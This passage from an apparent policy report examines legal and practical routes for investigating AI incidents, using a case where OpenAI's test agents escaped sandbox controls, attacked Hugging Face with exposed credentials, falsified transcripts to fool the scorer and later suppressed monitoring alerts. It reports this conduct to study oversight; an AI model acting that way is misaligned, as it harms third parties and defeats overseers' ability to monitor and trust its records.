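The only publicly known uses of these powers are requests for information. The Office sent the first ones to more than 30 providers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It called each one a "simple request for information". Under EU competition law, a company may decline to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for a misleading answer. The AI Act's list of fines has no exemption for declining a simple request, so a provider would be unwise to assume that the label allows it to decline.

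Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing a European news report, says the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient. There is no public sign yet that the Office has evaluated a model, demanded source code or appointed an expert.

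The Act could not have compelled access in July because its enforcement powers began in early August. The Office has since been able to ask about the incident, but OpenAI might dispute how far the Act applies. The definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and at least one model in the break-in was unreleased. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes this as a structural gap because the most dangerous tests may happen before release.

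Other lawyers disagree. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident, but that future incidents may not have to be reported. The Commission's guidelines support a broad reading because they treat a model's lifecycle as starting with its main training run. That argument is stronger for a model that the company later sells than for one it never releases. The Office could probably obtain documents about the events in July if it insisted, but OpenAI could more easily challenge a demand to test the unreleased model.

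### Researchers' access to platform data

The EU's Digital Services Act gives independent researchers their own way to request a company's internal data. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator, often Ireland's because many large platforms have their European headquarters there. The researcher must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, show that they can keep the data secure, and publish the results free of charge. The regulator has 80 working days to decide whether to send the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to object that disclosure would endanger security or trade secrets. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide the data. A company that breaks the Act can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover.

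These rules, like the US census rules, suit population research. Researchers may use the data only to study systemic risks in the EU and the measures platforms take against them. A study of how often a chatbot responds badly to users in crisis might qualify, but an inquiry into who was at fault for one death probably would not. Approval would also take too long for such an inquiry.

The Act also covers chatbots only indirectly. Article 40 applies to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. A chatbot that answers people privately is not obviously a platform or a search engine. ChatGPT's web search comes closest, and OpenAI reported that it had about 120 million monthly EU users for the six months to September 2025. A chatbot can also be covered as part of a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission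 opened an investigation into how X had deployed the chatbot Grok on its social network.

None of this would have helped with the July incident, which involved OpenAI's agents taking part in an internal hacking test. Even if the Commission treated ChatGPT's search feature as a very large search engine, the researchers' rights would cover only risks from that service.

### What California and New York require

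California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is a transparency law for developers of the most computationally expensive models. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute defines four kinds of incident:

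- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour.

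A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The risk must come from particular kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model's escape from its developer's control.

Goyal and colleagues report that the Hugging Face break-in did not trigger this duty, and the text of the law mostly supports them. Hugging Face said that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, which falls far short of bodily injury or a billion dollars of damage. The clause on deception may still apply, because the statute exempts only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself. Goyal and colleagues summarise the law too narrowly, as covering behaviour "outside of an evaluation". OpenAI was testing whether its models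 could break into computer systems, so if the models deceived OpenAI's monitors during the test, the exemption would not clearly apply.

OpenAI acknowledged in August that the models had bypassed the controls separating them from the internet, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). A model can bypass a control without deceiving anyone, and deception would also have to show a materially higher catastrophic risk to be reportable. On the public facts, Goyal and colleagues are probably right that OpenAI had no duty to report. But that depends on how the models bypassed the controls, and OpenAI, which decides whether to report, also holds most of the evidence.

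A later disclosure may fit the deception clause better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). If the agents did this during ordinary work, the evaluation exemption would not apply.

SB 53 gives investigators very little information or access, even when an incident is reportable. The developer must report the date, why the incident qualifies, a short description in plain language, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Nobody gains a right to read transcripts or test the model, and the reports are exempt from California's public records law. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation by a large developer. The law still helps investigators by forbidding materially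 misleading statements about catastrophic risk and protecting certain employees who report dangers. A developer that redacts a safety document the law requires it to publish must also keep the full version for five years.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027, so it could not have applied in July. As amended, it follows the California law closely but requires a report within 72 hours and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Officials would learn about an incident sooner, but the act would not give outside investigators access to the evidence. According to Huxiu, an Illinois law includes developing a model among the activities that trigger its duties, which may make it harder for a company to argue that an unreleased model is exempt.

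At the federal level, audit requirements for developers of the most advanced models exist only in bills. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would go much further than either state law. It would require developers to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and provide code, training data and weights on request, with penalties of at least $1 million a day. The bill is about testing models before deployment, but the power to demand weights would also make officials much better able to investigate an incident. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

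### Subpoenas and lawsuits

State attorneys general moved faster than the AI regulators did. OpenAI announced the break-in on 21 July. By 4 August, 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird had sent the company a letter telling it to preserve all related materials, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). A company that destroys evidence after receiving such a letter risks serious penalties in a later lawsuit, even though the letter is not a court order.

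Alabama went further on 20 August. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026), issued under the state's deceptive trade practices law, demanded evidence from OpenAI within 25 days. Its 16 requests cover all documents about the intrusion and the test that led to it, the names of everyone involved, the safety measures in place and any similar incidents. They also ask for the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing.

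The instructions require OpenAI to say who destroyed any relevant document that no longer exists, and when and why. The company may redact legally privileged material, such as advice from its lawyers, but not trade secrets. Someone responsible for the response must swear that the search was complete and that the company has withheld only privileged material. A voluntary inquiry would benefit from a similar statement.

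The subpoena is much better suited to office documents than to AI models. It covers "all materials" relating to the unreleased model, which read literally could include the weights. But OpenAI must deliver page images on a CD-ROM, DVD or external hard drive, and the subpoena does not provide for Alabama to run the model. It also contains no commitments about how the state would protect what it received. OpenAI would have a good security reason to refuse to send its weights to a government office on a hard drive. An attorney general who wants to examine a model should ask for supervised access to it instead.

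The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, has opened an inquiry into AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. A senior official described it as the first formal US enforcement action over rogue AI agents, according to IT之家's *加州检察长向OpenAI发出传票，调查AI网络安全风险* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The commission can demand documents and testimony, and federal courts enforce its demands. Federal law forbids the agency from publishing trade secrets.

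California has gone furthest. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation in September and an investigative subpoena to OpenAI at the end of the month (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI "thwarted" the investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office to share information.

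So far these are one side's allegations. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, although it had publicly disclosed only 27. If that is right, investigators have already learned an important fact that the company had not published, even without the underlying records.

The lawsuit should give California stronger tools through discovery, the stage at which each side can make the other provide evidence. A company in a California case normally has 30 days to respond to a demand for documents or data, and lawyers can question its staff under oath. If the company refuses, a judge can order it to comply. If it still refuses, the judge can fine it, treat a disputed fact as established or, in extreme cases, enter judgment against it. These sanctions could worry OpenAI more than the civil penalties Bonta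 is seeking, which are $2,500 for each violation by each defendant.

Courts can sometimes make a company disclose trade secrets. California law lets the owner refuse only if the refusal would not conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. A judge can also issue a protective order, which might let only the other side's outside lawyers and experts see the material. An expert could then examine a transcript or test a model without the public, or even the expert's own client, seeing the sensitive parts.

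Going through the courts requires someone with a legal claim who is willing to pursue it. According to Huxiu, Hugging Face had not publicly pursued OpenAI by early September and was working with it to repair the damage. Without the attorneys general, the incident might never have reached a court. Families have stronger personal reasons to sue after a death, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that several states had also subpoenaed OpenAI about harm to chatbot users and their safety. A settlement can still end a case before outsiders learn what the evidence contained.

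Subpoenas and discovery could compel documents and testimony about the July incident, and probably supervised tests of the model if a judge considered them necessary. But they might not produce this evidence quickly. California filed its suit almost four months after OpenAI announced the break-in, and the main dispute over evidence may still be ahead.

### Consent and the White House Accord

METR got access much sooner because OpenAI agreed to it, and published its findings in August. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation of the break-in, and they describe it as narrow. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices, working on seven questions that both sides had agreed on in advance. The researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report.

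Even on those terms, the investigation got outsiders much closer to the evidence than any regulator or court had at that point. But the company controlled what happened next. If METR had needed a seventh day or an eighth question, it would have had to ask OpenAI, and it had no legal means of compelling it to agree.

The White House Accord does little to change this. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to establish robust internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess whether those controls were effective, and set up a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding". The accord's text suggests that Congress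 might eventually turn these steps into law.

The accord came two months after the break-in and would not have compelled access even if it had existed in July. An auditor who checks a company's controls may learn a lot about why an incident happened, but the reported terms do not include a right to investigate incidents or publish findings. The company chooses the auditor, and if it cancelled the arrangement, the government's main remedy would be to criticize it.

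Consent will probably remain the usual route for independent investigators, because very few of them can use the others. The possibility of a subpoena can make a company more willing to agree. Investigators should try to get the terms in writing while that pressure is strong, because companies can refuse more easily once public attention has moved on.

### Terms to settle before work starts

Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individually negotiated contracts, whose terms the public can rarely see. They recommend standard terms, so that a company cannot shop around for a favourable auditor. No standard exists yet for incident investigations, but investigators should publish their agreement with their report, and the agreement should cover at least the following points.

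- Scope. The agreement should name the event, the period, the models and the kinds of evidence, and say whether investigators can run the model that was involved. It should also let them add questions when the evidence leads somewhere unexpected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom, which a fixed list of seven questions does not provide. If the company rejects a new question, it should give its reason in writing and the investigators should be free to publish the question.
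- Preservation of records. The company should stop routine deletion on the day it learns of the incident, before the parties have finished negotiating. The order should cover transcripts, logs, internal messages, training records, and a copy of each model with its settings. A named employee should list anything already lost, as Alabama's subpoena requires, and sign a statement that the search was complete.
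- Staff interviews. Investigators should choose whom to interview, including people who have left the company, and should be able to speak to them without a manager present. The company should release them from any confidentiality agreement that would prevent a full answer and promise not to retaliate. Interviewees may also need anonymity in the published report, since an employee who warned about a test beforehand could be easy to identify.
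- Security duties. The parties should settle who may see which records, on what machines, what investigators may copy and when they must delete it. A few team members might read the most sensitive material at the company's offices under a stricter agreement, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues suggest. The agreement should also explain what the investigators will do if someone steals their data or if a court or attorney general subpoenas their notes.
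- Publication. The company should have a short, fixed period to correct factual errors and request redactions, but no control over the conclusions. The investigators should be able to publish a redaction statement, a note of what the company removed and whether the conclusions depended on it. The agreement should also say whether the company's board and regulators will receive the full report.
- Withdrawal of access. The company may need to suspend access for a real security emergency, but it should have to explain why in writing and preserve all the evidence in the meantime. If access does not resume by an agreed date, the investigators should be free to announce that it ended, publish what they have found so far and tell regulators which records they had not yet seen. Payment should not depend on finishing, or the company could end an awkward investigation and save money by doing so.

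## Choosing the evidence and testing whether it is complete

Once both sides have signed an agreement, investigators have to choose their evidence and find out whether what they receive is complete. The company knows which records exist and the investigators don't, so it helps to work in a fixed order:

1. Write down the questions.
2. List the records that could answer each one, including any that outsiders hold.
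3. Have the custodian freeze those records before it repairs or rebuilds anything.
4. Learn how the custodian selected the records it hands over.
5. Test them for gaps and tampering.
6. Compare them with the records of the victim or another outsider.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety laboratory, took most of these steps when they investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. They published enough about their methods for others to see what worked and what they could not do.

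### What happened in July

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into software through a specified flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. It ran tens of thousands of agents at once, in separate environments with no direct internet access. Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report that 198 of them have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another.

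The agents could communicate because they all installed software from the same internal server. On 8 July an agent with an impossible task left a message on the server asking for ideas, and others replied. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. They reached the internet through flaws in the server and used Hugging Face credentials that were already exposed online. From 11 July they ran their own commands in Hugging Face's production systems, and they downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut them off on 13 July.

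OpenAI didn't know any of this at the time. When Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, an alert about activity inside OpenAI's systems prompted the inquiry that traced the attack to its own agents. About 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had turned off for the test.

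### Seven questions and the records behind them

METR and OpenAI agreed on the seven questions on 29 July. Six resembled questions that METR had already proposed for such incidents, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was about the design of the test.

| Question | Records that could answer it | What the investigators had |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part, and was OpenAI using them or only testing them? | Run and deployment records | Transcripts for each model; OpenAI's word on the research model's purpose |
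| What prompts and instructions did the agents receive? | Full prompts; messages from other agents | Transcripts and the message board |
| What did the agents do, and in what order? | Time-stamped logs, including the victim's | Transcripts without times for single actions; the message board; published timelines |
| What was their reasoning, and how did it change? | Raw chain of thought | Raw chain of thought from about 1,300 transcripts |
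| Did they take steps to conceal their actions? | Transcripts, plus a log the agents could not reach | Transcripts and the message board |
| Did they collaborate, and how? | Messages, matched to their writers and readers | The message board, matched to transcripts |
| Did the nature of the test contribute? | Task designs; repeat runs with different tasks | Transcripts and published research on the test |

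A table like this shows the weak points before work starts. For example, investigators cannot tell whether an agent edited a transcript by relying on the transcript it may have edited. Answering the last question requires an experiment in which investigators give the same model solvable tasks and see whether it still looks for ways to cheat. The investigators could not run it because OpenAI had shut down and encrypted the research model, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. METR's answer is that impossible tasks pushed agents to explore. OpenAI's 93 per cent figure supports this, but it is a correlation and cannot show how the model would have behaved on solvable tasks.

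The agreement excluded three subjects that METR had wanted such investigations to cover: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The scope left out the agents' use of improvised message boards, which had been going on since May, and the events of 19 July, when agents gained control of part of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

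OpenAI later published two important facts about the excluded subjects. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run that was using the server as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents also "rose sharply" during one of the research model's training runs. Anyone trying to decide who was responsible would want to start with these facts, but no independent investigator has reported on either. OpenAI did hire CrowdStrike, a security company, to help its lawyers and validate key findings. One OpenAI researcher told METR that training agents to collaborate might explain why they took instructions from one another, but METR could not pursue the idea.

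### Freezing the records

During a break-in, the security team wants to wipe compromised machines, but investigators need them copied first. On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had crashed the internal server, OpenAI took it offline and preserved its storage. The replacement started empty, and OpenAI told METR that the switch had erased every message on the earlier board. METR saw only one transcript from before the switch. The old messages may still exist in the preserved storage, so an investigator should ask for them.

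On 20 July OpenAI's responders preserved and then removed files that agents had left in an outside storage account. They disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, reinstalled the compromised machines and began to rebuild the whole cluster. OpenAI also copied the message board that day. Agents had obtained administrator access to the system hosting the board by 19 July, so they could have altered the board before OpenAI copied it. METR could not rule this out, but thinks it unlikely because it saw agents try to delete messages and never saw one succeed. An earlier copy, stored where the agents could not reach it, would have shown whether they had altered the board after that copy was made.

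The attorneys general's letter telling OpenAI to preserve evidence came too late to affect these decisions. A company therefore needs a standing rule that staff copy a machine's disk, and its memory if possible, before wiping the machine. They should also calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of each copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the copy, and give it to someone outside the company. Investigators who arrive weeks later can then check that the copies they receive are unchanged.

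The same rule should cover models. OpenAI kept the research model's weights in restricted storage, so it may still be possible to test the model later, although this did not help investigators in August.

### How the custodian chose the transcripts

The investigators' six days at OpenAI's offices came in three visits, although the original plan was for two days.

| Visit | Transcripts | Message-board entries | What METR could tell about coverage |
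|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | About 150,000, later 1.2 million | Too little to draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered a minority of the attack |
| 15–16 August | A further set of 1,196, overlapping the first; about 1,300 in all | 1.2 million | The transcripts covered nearly all the agents on the board |

OpenAI had assembled the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the flaws that agents had exploited. This is a sensible way to find attackers quickly, but it tends to miss agents that read about the attack and stayed out of it, so participation looks more common than it was. The choice of search terms also depends on what the company already thinks happened.

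The later set came from a much simpler rule. OpenAI supplied every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that contained the name of the message board's folder followed by the two letters agents used to begin their messages. The rule produced 1,074 transcripts from the research model and 122 from GPT-5.6 Sol. An outsider can understand the rule, work out what it might miss and ask the company to run it again.

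METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to request each dataset. It spoke to nine researchers in some depth, partly to learn how OpenAI had put the datasets together. Investigators should always ask about this in interviews, because documents rarely come with an explanation of how they were selected.

OpenAI's copy of the message board contained about 20 million files and folders. METR worked with the 1.2 million whose names began with the two letters the agents usually used. Most were fragments of larger files, and after reassembling them, METR had about 6,000 files and 63,000 separate messages. METR also examined a random sample of the other 18.8 million entries with an OpenAI researcher, and concluded that those entries did not look like deliberate communication.

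### Tracing a hundred messages

The board and the transcripts recorded some of the same events, so investigators can use the board to test whether the transcripts are complete. If an agent posted a message, its transcript should contain the action that posted it. Investigators can pick messages at random from the board and look for those actions. The share of messages with a matching action is an estimate of how much of the board's activity the transcripts cover.

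METR first tried this in early August with the 285 transcripts. Of 100 random messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and METR traced only three of those to their authors. Because the sample was so small, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true share runs from about 4 to 48 per cent, but that still rules out nearly complete coverage. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them, which narrows the interval to roughly 20 to 30 per cent.

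METR had proposed a broader set of data on 3 August. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing records because assembling the rest would have taken substantial time, and METR accepted this on condition that it could describe the gaps. After the test measured the gap, OpenAI collected the larger set. A general request for more data is easier for a company to dismiss than a calculation it has repeated itself.

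METR then drew another 100 messages and tested the full set of about 1,300 transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of them. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, usually because the transcript stopped early or had lost a stretch when the agent's environment reset. It could not find the author of the remaining message. (The itemised results in the appendix add up to 101, apparently because one message fits two categories.)

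These results answer two different questions. The set included the right agent for 99 of the 100 messages, and it included the action itself for 93. A confidence interval shows how far the true shares could be from these figures. For 99 out of 100, the lower limit is the share *p* at which a result that good or better would occur only 2.5 per cent of the time:

*p*¹⁰⁰ + 100 × *p*⁹⁹ × (1 − *p*) = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.946.

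The upper limit is the share at which a result that poor or worse would be equally rare:

1 − *p*¹⁰⁰ = 0.025, which gives *p* ≈ 0.9997.

The transcripts therefore probably came from agents responsible for between 94.6 and 99.97 per cent of the messages. The same method gives 86 to 97 per cent for the actions. METR concluded that the agents in its set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity and that the transcripts captured a little over 90 per cent of it. The 90 per cent figure fits the sample well, but "well over 95%", though reasonable as a best estimate, is slightly stronger than 100 messages can support.

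A perfect score would also have left some doubt. If a share *m* of the messages had no matching transcript, the chance of drawing 100 messages without hitting one of them would be (1 − *m*)¹⁰⁰. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives:

*m* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03.

So finding no misses in 100 traced messages is still compatible with about 3 per cent being missing, or roughly 1,900 of the 63,000 messages. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit is close to 3 divided by the sample size. Investigators would need to trace about 300 messages without a miss to lower the limit to 1 per cent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 per cent.

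How much missing transcripts matter depends on the question. A few would hardly change the finding that hundreds of agents collaborated. But METR also found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, and that none had done so. A single missing transcript could overturn the finding that none had.

The test covers only agents that posted on the main board. It cannot detect agents that only read messages or that used another channel, and METR did find some communication elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95 per cent of the unauthorised messages that passed through its server. METR had a similar understanding but did not check this carefully.

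The test also depends on who does the searching, in this case an AI agent. In the first round, METR's agent found who wrote three of the 15 attack messages, while OpenAI's more detailed search found who wrote six. The missed matches made the transcripts look less complete than they were. A false match would make them look more complete, so a person should check some matches by hand.

### Records that the agents could change

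At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contained entries that the agents had falsified. The true share is probably higher, because METR's search missed at least one case it already knew about. METR found only small and obvious experiments. It also looked for subtler tampering and found none, but it acknowledges that a sufficiently good forgery might be undetectable.

OpenAI, by contrast, says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its automatic graders and monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the two organisations mean different logs. They published on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report in advance. Investigators should ask for a list of every log, showing which program writes each one and whether the agent could have reached that program.

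Both organisations found that the agents were mainly trying to fool the automatic scorer, with little sign of attempts to deceive people. This is somewhat reassuring about motive, but a transcript falsified to fool a scorer is just as unreliable as one falsified to deceive people.

Logs need protection from the system they record. A company can send each entry immediately to a separate machine that accepts additions but not changes, using credentials that the agent never holds. It can also record the same activity at a second point, such as the network connection, so that a false entry in one log conflicts with the other. OpenAI would have had to take these steps before July. Investigators cannot add a second log afterwards, but they can give less weight to any finding that rests on only one log.

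### Comparing records with the victim's

The best evidence linking OpenAI's agents to the attack came from comparing OpenAI's records with Hugging Face's, which neither company could have done alone. On 20 July OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in the files they had preserved from the outside storage account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation.

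METR also relied on Hugging Face's published findings for some technical details of the attack, and its transcripts showed agents losing access at about the time Hugging Face said it had locked them out. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that Hugging Face's account included lines of code and evidence from its systems, while OpenAI published mostly text and left out the prompt it had given the agents. Investigators should contact the victim early, because the victim has less reason than the developer to hold back details and may delete its logs on a different schedule.

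METR's transcripts had no times for individual actions. To work out the order of events, METR estimated those times from moments when an agent had seen a clock. It tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them. Across about 139,000 predictions, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8 per cent were within five minutes, but the largest error was about nine hours. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and METR's estimates were within a few minutes of them.

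The two reports agree closely on the main events. METR puts the first theft of data from a Hugging Face server at around 04:40 on 11 July, and OpenAI puts it at 04:38. They put the first command an agent ran there at about 16:00 and 16:07 respectively. This is good evidence that METR interpreted its material correctly, but it does little to show that the material was sound, because both organisations used OpenAI's records.

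METR and OpenAI disagree on other points. Both describe an agent finding exposed Hugging Face credentials at about 09:40 on 10 July, but METR mentions two working credentials and OpenAI mentions 14. METR may have counted only the first ones the agent tried. The difference would matter to the account holders.

The reports also explain the attack differently. OpenAI describes it mainly as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test. METR found that the agents had worked out how to generate the secret codes within hours of starting the board. The agents wrongly assumed that the scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. METR's explanation seems better supported, because it draws on the agents' reasoning at the time and accounts for why they continued after they had the answers. If it is right, moving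 the solutions somewhere safer would not have removed the agents' main reason for attacking.

### Letting AI agents read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts contained millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process, so three people could not have read them in six days. METR used agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to do most of the reading. It used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided for free. METR took no payment for the work. OpenAI also raised the investigators' usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute and turned off cybersecurity filters that had been blocking the analysis.

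The investigators ran 12 searches across the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face or deceiving humans. For each section of a transcript, the model listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents examined the highest-rated entries and some random ones, then wrote up their findings. The researchers read selected passages themselves. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and METR didn't have time to read much of the output from several searches.

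The AI agents made mistakes that METR was slow to catch. One overlooked a large amount of data when it prepared a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. For example, an agent in the incident had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, but the AI agent that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR asked a second AI agent to review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the seriousness, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved.

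GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators. METR noticed no lies but was not confident that it would have detected one. The message counts are less at risk because ordinary software can check them. The findings most at risk are that agents rarely tried to deceive people and hardly ever thought of alerting them. The first depends on a reader recognising deception, and a reader that made excuses for the agents would tend to under-report it.

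METR is right that the investigation would have been impossible without AI in the time available, but future investigators could reduce the risk of relying on it. They could use a model from another developer, provided it runs inside the custodian's systems so that the transcripts stay there. They could also insert known examples of the behaviour into the transcripts and count how many the model finds. If it misses half of them, its failure to find real examples is weak evidence that there are none. People could also read a random sample of the transcripts without seeing the model's conclusions.

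### The redaction terms and the critics

OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, but METR could still describe the general scope and terms of the agreement. METR's confidential version contained more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' chain of thought, and OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others in curly brackets and marked the parts whose meaning it was unsure of. OpenAI also removed some figures and information about how it had trained and used the research model.

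One of OpenAI's redactions affects the evidence on completeness. METR calculated that resets had erased 7.5 per cent of the agents' running time after they found the board, then lowered its estimate of the lost activity to 3 or 4 per cent. OpenAI removed the reasons for the lower figure, so outsiders cannot check the adjustment, although the tracing test suggests a similar answer. METR states on the first page that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

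OpenAI also commented on the structure, emphasis and tone of several drafts, and METR made changes in response. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

Critics thought the terms were much too narrow. They objected to the small team, limited dates, fixed questions, lack of access to the main model and use of GPT-5.6 Sol to review the incident. Some refused to call the report independent, because OpenAI could edit it and METR needs the company's goodwill to be invited back. Common Dreams reports that Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI responded to METR's findings by calling for a federal agency to investigate AI companies.

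METR considers the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI let outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, and invited them back twice to address gaps they had pointed out. METR also found OpenAI's staff forthcoming.

METR has the better case on the quality of the evidence, because the final set of transcripts was large, came from a clear rule and passed a test that outsiders can follow. Most companies offer less when they report on themselves. The critics are more persuasive on scope, since the investigators could explain in detail how the agents organised the attack but could not examine why OpenAI's staff let the June run continue or what the research model had learned in training. The precedent may also be less helpful than METR hopes, because the next company with an incident could offer seven questions and thirty excerpts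 and quote METR's praise to defend those terms.

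## Choosing an access arrangement

During the Hugging Face inquiry, METR read raw transcripts at OpenAI's offices, but OpenAI assembled every dataset and provided the computing. Investigators can reach confidential evidence in other ways too. There are six main arrangements, and one investigation can use several of them:

- Embedded evaluators work inside the company.
- In a locked room, investigators read records on a machine with no network connection and leave without copies.
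- In a trusted research environment run by a neutral body, approved investigators analyse evidence that the company has deposited there.
- With code-to-data access, the company runs the investigators' code on its own records, as OpenSAFELY does with patients' records.
- Company staff can run queries on request and report the answers.
- The company can hand copies to investigators who have a legal duty to keep them confidential.

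| Arrangement | Reach | Leak risk | Speed | Cost | Can the company watch or steer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially the widest: models, internal records and staff | Moderate: people remember what they read | Immediate if already in place; otherwise days to months | High: skilled people for weeks, plus computing | Can watch most of the work; can steer through scope, staff approval and redactions |
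| Locked room | Source code, training data and fixed sets of records; rarely a large running model | Low | Weeks to agree, then slow to use | Moderate, mostly experts' time | Can watch visitors; a court order can limit steering |
| Neutral trusted research environment | Whatever the company deposits | Moderate: one store attracts thieves | Fast once it exists; years to build | Very high if it runs large models | Cannot watch; can steer only by choosing what to deposit |
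| Code-to-data access | Large sets of logs; poor for open-ended reading | Low if someone checks the results | Hours or days per query once it works | Moderate, mostly engineering | Sees every query; can leave records out |
| Queries by company staff | Whatever the staff look for and report | Very low | Days | Low | Controls nearly everything |
| Copies in confidence | Documents and logs; almost never weights | High | Fast once agreed | Low for the company; investigators pay for security | Cannot watch; can steer by choosing what to send |

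These are typical cases, and contracts differ. Letting the company watch the investigators' work can compromise an investigation even if the company never interferes. If it sees them search for one manager's messages, it learns whom they suspect and has time to prepare an explanation.

### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

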